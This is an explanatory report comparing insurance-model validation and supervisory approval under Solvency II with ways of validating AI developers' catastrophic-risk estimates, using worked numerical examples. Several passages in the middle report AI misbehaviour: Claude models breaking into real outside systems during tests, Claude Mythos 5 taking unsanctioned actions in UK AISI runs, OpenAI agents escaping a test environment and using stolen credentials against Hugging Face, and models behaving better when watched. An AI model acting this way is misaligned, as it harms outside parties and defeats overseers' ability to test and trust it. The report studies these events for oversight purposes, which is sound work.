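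Passing a test at the 1-in-10 level, however, is little evidence that a model is right about the tail. The flood insurer's 1-in-10 loss is €50 million whether the exponent is 2 or 1.5, and a normal distribution centred on zero could be scaled to give the same figure. All three would do equally well in a test at that level, but their 1-in-200 losses are €224 million, €368 million and about €100 million respectively. The other validation tools are mostly ways of checking the part of the tail that this test doesn't reach.

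In a **sensitivity test**, the validator changes an assumption and recalculates the result, as in the earlier example with two probabilities for a cyberattack. This shows which assumptions deserve the most scrutiny, but not which values are right. Changing assumptions one at a time also misses errors that matter only in combination.

**Stability tests** check whether the result holds after small changes that shouldn't matter much, such as a new set of random numbers or one more year of data. The usual estimate of the flood exponent is the number of floods divided by the sum of ln(x/50), where x is each flood's cost in millions of euros. Suppose four floods give a sum of 2, so the exponent is 2. A fifth flood then costs €300 million, which adds 1.79 to the sum. The exponent falls to 1.32 and, with the yearly chance of a flood still at 10%, the 1-in-200 loss rises from €224 million to €485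 million. One observation has more than doubled the requirement, so the earlier figure was less reliable than it appeared.

Stress tests estimate how much a severe event would cost the firm. Validators can then check the probability of a loss that size under the model. If an event that happened within living memory is rated as a 1-in-10,000 event, the model's tail is probably too thin. A reverse stress test, which Article 242 of the Delegated Regulation requires, starts from the insurer's failure and works back to the most likely causes. This method is good at finding omitted risks and combinations that nobody thought to simulate, but it depends on the imagination of the people conducting it.

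**Benchmarking** compares the model with other firms' models, published research or the standard formula. If a result is unusual, validators look for the reason, and the difference may be justified. Benchmarking won't reveal a mistake that the whole industry makes, because every model will look normal.

### Profit and loss attribution

Validators can use the test in Article 123 every year, even quiet ones. The insurer breaks down its actual profit or loss by cause and checks whether the risk categories in its model explain it. Under Guideline 31, this profit or loss excludes money the insurer raised from investors or paid out to them, because those movements don't result from risk.

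Suppose an insurer's own funds fall from €1,000 million to €930 million in a year when it raises €50 million in new capital and pays a €20 million dividend. Excluding the new capital and the dividend, it lost €100 million.

| Source | Effect on own funds |
| --- | --- |
| Profit the insurer expected | +€30 million |
| Storm claims above expectation | −€55 million |
| Fall in share prices | −€45 million |
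| Change in interest rates | +€10 million |
| Unexplained | −€40 million |
| Total | −€100 million |

A loss of €100 million may be well within the forecast, so the back-test wouldn't flag it, but the unexplained €40 million should still cause concern. It might come from business interruption claims that nobody had put in the model, in which case the insurer has discovered the omission in an ordinary bad year instead of a ruinous one. The method works because the parts have to add up to a total that accountants calculate separately. It won't reveal a risk that caused no loss that year, and it can't show whether the model correctly estimates the probability of extreme losses from the risks it includes.

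### Which evidence could do these jobs for AI

| Insurer's tool | Nearest AI evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of single components | Capability evaluations and trials with novices | A measured link from test scores to what real attackers achieve |
| Back-testing | Incidents and near misses | A reliable count, a unit of exposure and models that stay the same for years |
| Sensitivity tests | The same calculation | Nothing, if the developer has a numerical risk model |
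| Stability tests | Repeated evaluations with other prompts, tools and testers | Agreement on how much variation is acceptable |
| Stress and reverse stress tests | Attempts to break the safeguards, and scenarios that work backwards from a catastrophe | Probabilities for the failures found |
| Benchmarking | One outside team reviewing several developers | A common risk measure and a standard formula |
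| Profit and loss attribution | Tracing incidents to their causes | A separately measured total that the causes must add up to |

Capability evaluations become less informative as models improve. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

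A more basic problem with incident data is that a developer may have to search for its incidents, whereas an insurer knows when it has paid a claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, its staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

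The wider search makes the count more credible, but a model from the same family did the second stage of the review. An insurance supervisor would ask how Anthropic had tested that reviewer, for instance by hiding known incidents among the transcripts. The search found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. This count and the four incidents in 481 million transcripts are both accurate, but neither gives the rate in ordinary use. Most of the transcripts probably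 gave the model no opportunity to do such harm, and the tests gave it far more freedom than most customers would.

Near misses are still worth collecting because they can expose a broken control before anyone gets hurt. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. An insurer's model would have included that filter as a working control for all eleven months. A validator who regularly sent the filter test requests might have found the gap within days.

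The closest example of attribution is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which traces the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults before, so its existing categories covered them. But incidents have no equivalent of the €100 million total, so there is no unexplained remainder to reveal a missing category.

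Unlike a storm, an AI model might behave better when it is being watched, which creates a difficulty for validation that has no counterpart in insurance. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. This kind of back-test is useful evidence against frequent misbehaviour, since many people use these models every day, but weeks without a catastrophe can hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

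### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review is one of the fullest published examples of an outsider testing a developer's conclusion about catastrophic risk. METR assessed the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model doing important work pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

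Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that controls would probably stop catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about. The hardest claim for any validator to test is that Anthropic has considered enough ways in which things could go wrong. The report lists its own limitations, much as Guideline 35 would require, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which no insurance supervisor would count as independent.

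Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

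The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

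METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but doubted the methods Anthropic used to assess it. An insurer in that position would be in trouble even if its SCR were correct, because Article 124 requires a validation process that can show the SCR is correct. METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regime with a numerical limit should therefore ask its validators for two separate opinions, one on the estimate and one on whether the developer's methods would have detected a breach.

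METR had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

The October review had its own weakness, since reviewers who see only a report can't discover what its writers left out. Access has since improved. According to Kanehiro Akinai of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

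Two November publications show what wider access can change. METR used extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe most of what was missing, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version.

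METR also tried something closer to benchmarking in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A single team that sees evidence from all four companies can notice when one is an outlier, but the team's blind spots will affect all four assessments.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. This is a serious problem for a regime that requires a single validated number, but less so for the narrower tests above, because a validator can check whether a filter works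 or an incident count is complete without a settled theory of the overall risk.

### Independence from the company

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do the job at all because it has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify a person.

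METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't made it deferential. The point about authority is stronger, because METR had only the access that Anthropic chose to give. An insurer's validators also depend on the firm, but a public supervisor backs them, with a legal right to information and the power to refuse the model.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much such access depends on the company's own staff. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

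*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

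Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave him no further explanation. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

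The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. But if staff learn what they can't disclose only when a colleague is fired, they will tell an outside validator less than they know, even if every firing was justified. The validator may never realize that information is missing.

EIOPA's validation guidelines wouldn't have prevented this because, although they separate validators from the model's builders, they don't limit the insurer's power to dismiss either. An AI regime would need to go further. It could require the developer and the validator to agree in writing, before work starts, on what staff may share, and to refer disagreements about access to the regulator. It could also require the developer to notify the regulator before dismissing anyone who has been dealing with the validator,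 and to give its reasons in confidence. The developer could still dismiss someone for leaking secrets, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether they had done so.

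## Proving that the model is used in decisions

Validators test a model only from time to time, so Solvency II also includes a use test, which is meant to give the firm's own managers a reason to care whether the model is accurate. Article 120 requires each insurer to show that its model is widely used and plays an important role in how it runs the business, including managing risk, making decisions, and working out how much capital the firm needs and how to allocate it across the business. The insurer must also recalculate its SCR about as often as it uses the model for other purposes.

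### Why use should improve a model

CEIOPS, the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, justified the use test by arguing that a supervisor has little reason to trust a model that the firm doesn't trust enough to use (CEIOPS, 2009). If the model only produces a capital figure for the supervisor, the firm benefits when that figure is low and has no reason to keep the model up to date. The use test is meant to give the firm a stake in the model's accuracy.

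Suppose an insurer's model puts its 1-in-200 storm loss at €300 million when the true figure is €400 million. Its capital requirement will then be too low, which may suit its shareholders. But if the insurer also uses the model to buy reinsurance, it may buy cover only up to €300 million and have to pay the next €100 million itself. Managers who understand this will press the modellers to get the figure right. CEIOPS wanted firms to use their models enough to create this pressure, and EIOPA kept the idea in Guideline 11.

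### Which uses count

Typical uses of the model include allocating capital to business lines, pricing products, choosing reinsurance and investments, and setting risk limits. CEIOPS drew up a long list of such uses but advised against making it compulsory, because no list could suit every insurer and any list would soon be out of date. Firms might also use the model for unsuitable decisions just to comply. Even among 18 large insurers with relatively sophisticated models, CEIOPS found that use varied widely.

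EIOPA agreed. Its test was whether the model fits the business, supports decisions and forms an integral part of risk management, and when it presented the draft guidelines it told supervisors not to apply a "checklist approach of uses". The European Commission had to make the test specific enough to enforce, so Article 226 of the Delegated Regulation sets nine conditions. Among other things, the board must regularly discuss the model's results, and the firm must use the model to assess how important decisions would change its risks and act on the model's ranking of risks where relevant. A firm that leaves the model out of part of its governance must explain why.

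Managers don't have to follow the model. CEIOPS expected them to allow for its weaknesses and to record their reasons when they decided against its output. CEIOPS also wanted them to record their reasons when they agreed with the output, since managers can follow a model without understanding it.

### Interviews, minutes and delays

Under Guideline 13, supervisors should consider interviewing directors and senior executives and reading board minutes. A supervisor could ask a director which decision the model last changed, then look for that decision in the minutes. CEIOPS also suggested that firms send a questionnaire to everyone who uses the model's results, asking how and why they use them.

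The PRA sometimes interviews non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't manage the firm. The PRA doesn't expect them to be modelling experts, but they should be able to explain:

- the model's main strengths, limitations and judgements;
- the assumptions and judgements that most affect the result;
- the information and advice that convinced the board that the model and its output were appropriate.

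Executives must explain the model to directors in simple terms, including when its results might be wrong. Directors who still don't understand it as well as they are expected to should demand more time and support. In the running example, a director should know that the uplift estimate is based on five people's answers, that two of the five work for the developer, and that the average depends heavily on the highest values.

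Under Guideline 12, the insurer must monitor the delay between finding a fault in the model and fixing it, and be able to show that the delay is appropriate. Suppose validators find in March that a model omits an important type of claim, the board approves a correction in June and the supervisor approves it in December. From June to December, the approved version still determines the SCR, but managers should also take the corrected version into account. EIOPA requires the insurer to make sure that its use of the model in decisions remains appropriate during this period. A long delay between the validators' finding and the board's approval would be more worrying, because it would suggest that managers were not relying on the model to make decisions.

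### What insurers report

In a 2008 survey by the consultancy Towers Perrin, before Solvency II, 55% of insurers said they needed substantial work before capital models could guide their decisions, as reported in *Insurers still grappling with ERM implementation*. The table compares Grant Thornton's *Capital Modelling* (2017), a survey of general insurers, with the firm's *Capital modelling* (2024).

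| Use of the model's output | 2017 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying reinsurance | 91% | 93% |
| The firm's own risk and solvency assessment | 100% | 90% |
| Managing risk appetite | 88% | 81% |
| Strategic decisions | 79% | 81% |
| Business planning | 88% | 79% |
| Setting targets for return on capital | 59% | 45% |
| Setting investment strategy | 44% | 40% |
| Pricing and product design | Not listed | 36% |

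Judging by the percentages, the survey had only about 35 respondents in 2017 and 40 in 2024, and the mix of firms changed, so the small declines may not reflect a real change. Some respondents used the standard formula. The low figure for investment may also be reasonable, because general insurers tend to have simple investment strategies. The figure for pricing is harder to justify, since prices affect which risks an insurer takes on.

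These surveys probably overstate how much firms use their models. In 2024, 59% of respondents were heads of capital, who have an interest in saying that their model matters. A firm can also report using the model in business planning even if the model did not change the plan. In 2017, almost two years after Solvency II took effect, 62% still named embedding the model and increasing its use as a key priority.

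Boards seem to be involved, but not deeply. In a survey by the consultancy LCP, *Market Insights Report* (2025), 71% of firms said their boards were "moderately involved" in reviewing or challenging the model, and larger firms were more likely to report deep involvement. An undated news report, *Senior insurance executives do not understand economic capital models, KPMG survey finds*, says insurers don't get the full strategic benefit of their models because executives understand them poorly. None of these surveys tested whether using the models had made them more accurate.

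### Separate models and tuned models

An insurer could evade the use test by keeping one model for the supervisor and another for its own decisions, so CEIOPS insisted on a single modelling framework. A trader's daily tool and the annual capital calculation can differ, but the firm must be able to reconcile their results. CEIOPS considered it a warning sign if a model's results looked low compared with the firm's own solvency assessment and the firm couldn't explain the gap. In the 2024 survey, 71% of firms used their capital model to form their own view of how much capital they needed. The survey doesn't show whether the other firms used a different model for this or had no view of their own.

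Tuning is harder to prevent, because using the model can encourage it. Suppose the head of a business unit gets a bonus if the unit earns 15% on the capital the model allocates to it. The unit earns €12 million on €100 million of capital, or 12%. If the head persuades the modellers that the unit needs only €80 million, the return rises to 15% without any change in the business. CEIOPS recognised this conflict of interest when senior managers set the model's parameters and their pay depends on its output. Because the use test contributes to this problem and can't solve it, CEIOPS responded with controls on who may change the model.

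The argument that errors cost the firm money is also weaker for rare losses. If losses above the SCR happen once in 50 years instead of once in 200, a manager who stays for five years has a 90% chance of never seeing one. Errors in the ordinary claims forecast will show up much sooner. The use test is therefore weakest for the part of the distribution that determines the SCR.

### The decisions an AI risk model should affect

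For an AI developer, a release is the most visible decision, but some important ones come earlier.

| Decision | What the estimate should help decide | Record that would show it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Whether to start, continue or pause a training run | A forecast made before the developer committed the computing power, with the result that would pause the run |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and AI agents may use the model, and with what permissions | An approval giving the estimated risk at each level of access |
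| Release | Whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards | A comparison of the options, including delay |
| Security spending | Which protections to fund first | A budget ranking projects by how much they should reduce risk |
| Withdrawal | When to restrict a model already in use | A trigger set in advance, with minutes of what managers did when the estimate reached it |

The budget may be the most revealing record of whether a developer uses its risk model. A developer whose estimates are always far below the limit might never have delayed a release because of them, even if it takes the model seriously. But it still has to divide its spending between safeguards, such as better protection against theft and a better filter for dangerous requests, and a useful risk model should influence that choice.

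### How estimates enter Anthropic's decisions

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

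Parts of this would help satisfy a use test. Staff criticisms go to the two decision-makers along with the report. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports and the model falls within the reports' scope, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. An insurance supervisor would have to get this kind of account from board minutes and interviews, whereas Anthropic promises to publish it, subject to redactions.

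Anthropic's policy contains no numerical limit, so no estimate automatically stops a release, though readers can learn from its reports why Anthropic went ahead. Anthropic commits to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it proceeds.

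The timing is also looser than under Article 120. Risk Reports don't accompany every release, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards wouldn't trigger that requirement, even though it could raise the risk. The policy commits Anthropic to reporting noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but generally in a later report. A regime with a numerical limit would need a new estimate before any release that could change the estimated risk.

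Anthropic's process may not be typical, but none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had published a probability limit for its releases.

### A late rise in the estimate

Suppose the running example's limit of one percentage point applies to the average estimate. The developer plans to release the model on 15 March. A supervisor reads this invented file in June:

| Date | Entry |
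| --- | --- |
| 12 January | The experts' median uplift is 1.2 and the average rise is 0.86 points. The board approves the release |
| 8 March | A trial shows that the model helps novices more than expected. The experts double their estimates of the proportional increase, and the average rise becomes 1.68 points |
| 9 March | The risk team tells the chief executive that the release would breach the limit |
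| 10 March | The product team proposes an extra filter and assumes that it will remove half of the added uplift. The estimate returns to 0.86 points |
| 12 March | Staff finish a two-day test of the filter |
| 13 March | The chief executive approves the release |

On paper, the developer used its model, because managers added a filter when the estimate rose, and the estimate then fell. But before anyone had finished testing the filter, the product team assumed it would remove half of the added uplift. The team wanted the release to go ahead and knew roughly what figure it needed. The filter has to remove about 41% of the added uplift to meet the limit. If it removes only a quarter, the average rise is 1.27 points. The file doesn't mention a delay, an independent review of the test or any further consultation with the experts.

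The supervisor should interview the risk team, the product team and a non-executive director separately. If the director never heard about the 1.68 figure, the board approved a different release from the one that took place. The supervisor should also ignore the fact that nothing bad had happened by June, because three months without incident are almost as likely at 1.68 points as at 0.86.

A more convincing file would show that the developer postponed the release, had an independent validator test the filter and asked the experts to revise their answers after seeing the results. The delay would clearly show that the estimate had changed a decision. An AI regulator could make this the default by requiring independent review of any new assumption that brings an estimate back under the limit.

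The use test would need to give AI developers less flexibility than it gives insurers. An insurer may depart from its model's output if it explains why, because it must still hold the required capital. A developer that releases an AI model whose risk exceeds a binding limit has breached that limit, however well it documents its reasons.

### Who pays for an error

The incentive argument depends on a firm suffering when its model is wrong. An insurer bears the losses only until its own funds run out, and then its policyholders bear them. With AI, other people may bear most of the harm from the start.

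Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $500 million to its developer and adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the developer expects to bear 5% of any damage through lawsuits and lost business, its expected cost is $50 million, so releasing early is profitable for the developer but harmful overall. If the true increase is two points, the expected damage rises by another $1 billion but the developer's expected cost rises by only $50 million, so it has little financial reason to find out which figure is right.

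Competition weakens the incentive further. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even a developer that cares about the harm might therefore release a model despite a high risk estimate, which would give it a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

A developer has a stronger incentive to estimate risk accurately when it would be among the victims. An AI agent that sabotages research inside the company, or a thief who steals a valuable model, harms the developer directly. Its use of risk estimates to set agents' permissions or security budgets is therefore better evidence than a release memo that it wants the estimates to be accurate. Legal liability could extend this incentive to harm outside the company, but only up to the amount the developer could pay, and a catastrophe might cost far more.

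## The supervisor's review and decision

A developer may have little financial reason to correct a risk estimate that is too low, so someone else has to decide whether to rely on it, as the supervisor does for insurers. In the UK, permission to use an internal model is legally an exception, in which the PRA waives or modifies the rule that requires the insurer to use the standard formula. The insurer has to show that its model deserves the exception, and if it can't, it has to use the standard formula.

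### From first talks to a complete file

The PRA's *Solvency II internal models* (2023), the consultation draft of its policy on permissions, describes the procedure in detail. According to Hymans Robertson's *PRA Policy Statement 2/24* (2024), a consultancy's summary of the final policy, the PRA made no material changes to its internal model proposals.

The PRA wants to hear from applicants as early as possible. If the model is complex, the PRA and the firm may agree on a pre-application review, in which the PRA comments on the model before the firm formally applies. The firm should already have put the model through a full validation cycle, so that the PRA isn't doing the firm's testing for it. Under the PRA's *Application for internal model approval*, a chapter of SS17/16, a material change after filing is likely to require a new application. An AI developer would similarly have to freeze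 the version of the AI model and safeguards it wanted the regulator to review.

The left column below gives the main items in an insurer's file, and the right column suggests what an AI developer could supply.

| Insurer's file | AI developer's equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmation that the firm has not knowingly omitted any relevant fact | The same |
| How long the firm has used the model in its own decisions | Past releases, delays and access decisions that relied on the estimate |
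| How the model covers all material quantifiable risks | The harms in the estimate, and those the developer can't quantify |
| Technical specification, with reasons for every assumption that has a material effect on the SCR | Attack scenarios, formulas and records of expert judgement |
| The firm's own account of the model's weaknesses, with a plan to fix them | The same |
| The last validation report, and what the firm did about each recommendation | The same, without redactions |
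| The SCR under both the model and the standard formula, in as much detail as possible | The estimate, and the restrictions that would apply without it |
| Policy for changing the model | Which changes to the AI model or its safeguards need fresh approval |

The PRA may also ask an applicant to run the proposed model on its position a year earlier and explain why the SCR has changed. An AI regulator could ask a developer to apply its method to its previous AI model as well as the new one. Reviewers could then compare the estimate for the previous model with evidence from trials and incidents since its release.

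### Six months, with interruptions

The PRA first tells the firm whether the application is complete. It may then ask for more information, giving reasons, which can extend the six-month period for a decision. The firm must keep all the model's documentation available throughout. Under Article 34 of the Directive, EU supervisors can also investigate at an insurer's premises.

If the PRA thinks it is unlikely to approve the model as submitted, it may tell the firm what to adjust or which safeguards it would impose. The firm can withdraw its application at any time before the decision.

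A group with insurers in several EU countries can apply for one model to cover them all. Under Article 231, the supervisors concerned have six months to reach a joint decision. Any of them can refer a disagreement to EIOPA during that time. If they don't agree and none of them has referred the matter, the group's lead supervisor decides. A national supervisor who thinks the group model fits a local insurer badly can still impose a capital add-on or, in exceptional cases, make that insurer use the standard formula. This arrangement would suit AI models, which developers usually release in many countries at once, but countries would first have to agree on a lead supervisor.

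### What a review costs

The PRA (2026) proposed application fees ranging from £55,000 or so for a small insurer to several hundred thousand pounds for a large group:

| Proposed UK fee, 2026/27 | Smallest firms | Largest firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application for a single insurer's model | £57,500 | £307,500 |
| Application for a group model | £67,500 | £347,500 |
| Annual maintenance, general insurer | £35,000 | £212,500 |
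| Annual maintenance, life insurer | £47,500 | £277,500 |

The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, described the changes between these proposals and the final policy as minor. The new rates took effect on 13 July. Under the PRA's fee rules, a firm that withdraws its application gets no refund.

Figures for the number of staff who review models are hard to find, but the fees give a rough idea. The PRA proposed charging £230 an hour for a technical specialist's work on company restructurings. At that rate, the largest application fee would pay for about 1,500 hours, or roughly one specialist for a year. The £8.4 million that the PRA expects in annual maintenance fees, from banks and insurers together, would pay for about 24 specialists. Even if the true staffing is several times higher, it costs little compared with the hundreds of millions that Chaplin says a large insurer may spend on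 its model, so supervision on this scale depends on the firm doing most of the work.

Financial Reporter's *PRA approves Solvency II models for 19 insurers* covers the first UK approvals, shortly before the regime began in January 2016. Counts of refusals and withdrawals are harder to find. A low number of refusals would mean little, because a firm that expects a refusal can withdraw first, and a firm that is discouraged in early talks may never apply.

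### Indicators without a pass mark

The PRA uses quantitative indicators to decide where its reviewers should look first. These indicators work for risks that are similar across firms, such as a fall in a widely held share index. For those risks, the PRA can assess whether a firm's figures for each risk, and for the links between risks, look strong enough for the 1-in-200 standard. Suppose four insurers estimate the 1-in-200 fall in the same index at between 38% and 45%, and a fifth estimates it at 28%. A reviewer would start with the fifth. That firm may have a good reason for its lower figure, such as protection against large falls that it has counted in the wrong place, or it may have calibrated its model on an unusually calm decade.

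The indicators also contribute to the final decision, but the PRA states in SS17/16 that they don't mechanically determine a pass or fail. Its decision depends on the model itself and any safeguards. Reviewers adapt the indicators to the firm's own risks, and a firm that does well on them must still meet the other requirements, such as those on data and methods. Reviewers also consider whether the calibration as a whole would still be appropriate if conditions or the balance of risks changed.

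An insurer's model can be cautious on each risk and still understate the total. Suppose the PRA's benchmark for an insurer is a 1-in-200 loss of £300 million on underwriting and £400 million on investments, with a correlation of 0.5. The square-root formula from earlier gives a total of £608 million. The insurer's own figures are £315 million and £420 million, each 5% above the benchmark, but it assumes a correlation of 0.25. Its total is £585 million, about 4% too low. A reviewer who checked only the two separate risks would have passed the model. If the PRA used a fixed pass mark, every firm would also know exactly how low its figures could go.

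The legal standard for an insurer's capital is a number, but the supervisor can't enforce it just by comparing numbers, because the insurer's figure comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. Likewise, if a law capped AI risk at 1 in 100,000 a year and a developer estimated its risk at 1 in 200,000, someone would still have to judge whether the estimate was credible. The law should therefore specify who makes that judgement, what criteria they use and what right of appeal there is.

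Indicators could help an AI regulator too, because some inputs shouldn't depend on which company makes the estimate. In the running example, 20 attempts a year gave an average rise of 2.08 percentage points. A developer that assumed only five attempts would report a rise of 0.55 points from the same expert answers, and would meet the one-point limit. If two developers model the same kind of attack, a reviewer could spot this difference in minutes. The regulator could also set the number of attempts itself, so that developers couldn't meet the limit by assuming fewer.

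### Possible outcomes

The PRA can approve a model, approve it with safeguards or refuse it, and it explains any safeguard or refusal in writing. It can also refuse a partial model if the firm's plan to extend it is inadequate.

Safeguards became possible because the PRA changed what an applicant has to prove. The earlier rule, in the PRA's *Applications for Approval of Full and Partial Internal Models*, required a firm to demonstrate that its model satisfied the requirements. Under *Applications for Permission to Use Full and Partial Internal Models*, a firm can instead identify the requirements it doesn't satisfy and explain why. A firm with a flawed model no longer has to choose between hiding the flaw and losing the application. This change would be worth copying for AI, where any developer that applies honestly will have to admit serious shortcomings.

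The PRA calls this kind of flaw a residual model limitation. It can address the flaw with an add-on or with a requirement safeguard, which restricts how the firm runs its business or uses the model. For example, a simplified method might be good enough only while the firm's exposure to a risk stays below a certain size, so the PRA could require the firm to keep its exposure below that size.

Neither is available for a serious flaw. In the PRA's *Solvency II* (2024), its policy on capital add-ons, the PRA measures the gap between the SCR from the firm's model and the SCR from a version corrected to reflect the firm's actual risks:

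| Gap as a share of the SCR | How the PRA expects to treat it |
| --- | --- |
| Under 10% | It may still be significant, depending on factors such as the likely harm to policyholders |
| 10% to just under 15% | Significant, unless there is strong evidence otherwise |
| 15% or more | Significant |

When the PRA first grants permission, it will consider an add-on only for a gap that isn't significant, and it expects a firm's residual add-ons to total less than 10% of the SCR. A firm can also cover a weakness with its own upward adjustment inside the model. The PRA generally doesn't let a firm offset a deficiency in one part of the model with excessive caution in another, though it can make exceptions.

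The PRA tells applicants to prepare for a possible refusal, because the standard formula may no longer suit the firm, for instance after a merger. If the formula badly understates a firm's risk, the PRA can add capital to the formula's figure too.

### An add-on for one weak assumption

Suppose a UK insurer has the benchmark losses from the example above, £300 million on underwriting and £400 million on investments. Reviewers accept both figures. The insurer assumes a correlation of 0.25 between the two losses, based on 15 years of records that include no severe crisis, but reviewers consider 0.5 more realistic.

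| | Correlation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCR from the insurer's model | 0.25 | £556.8 million |
| SCR from the corrected model | 0.5 | £608.3 million |
| Add-on | | £51.5 million, or 9.2% |

The gap is below 10%, so the PRA could treat it as residual, approve the model and require the extra £51.5 million. If reviewers thought the correlation was 0.6, the gap would be £71 million, or 12.7%. The PRA would then probably find the flaw significant, and the insurer would have to correct the model to get approval.

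A fixed add-on can become too small. If the insurer doubles its underwriting risk, its own model gives an SCR of £800 million and the corrected model gives £872 million, so the fixed add-on is £20 million too small. The PRA can therefore express an add-on as a formula. An add-on set at 9.2% of the insurer's modelled SCR would rise to £74 million, slightly more than necessary.

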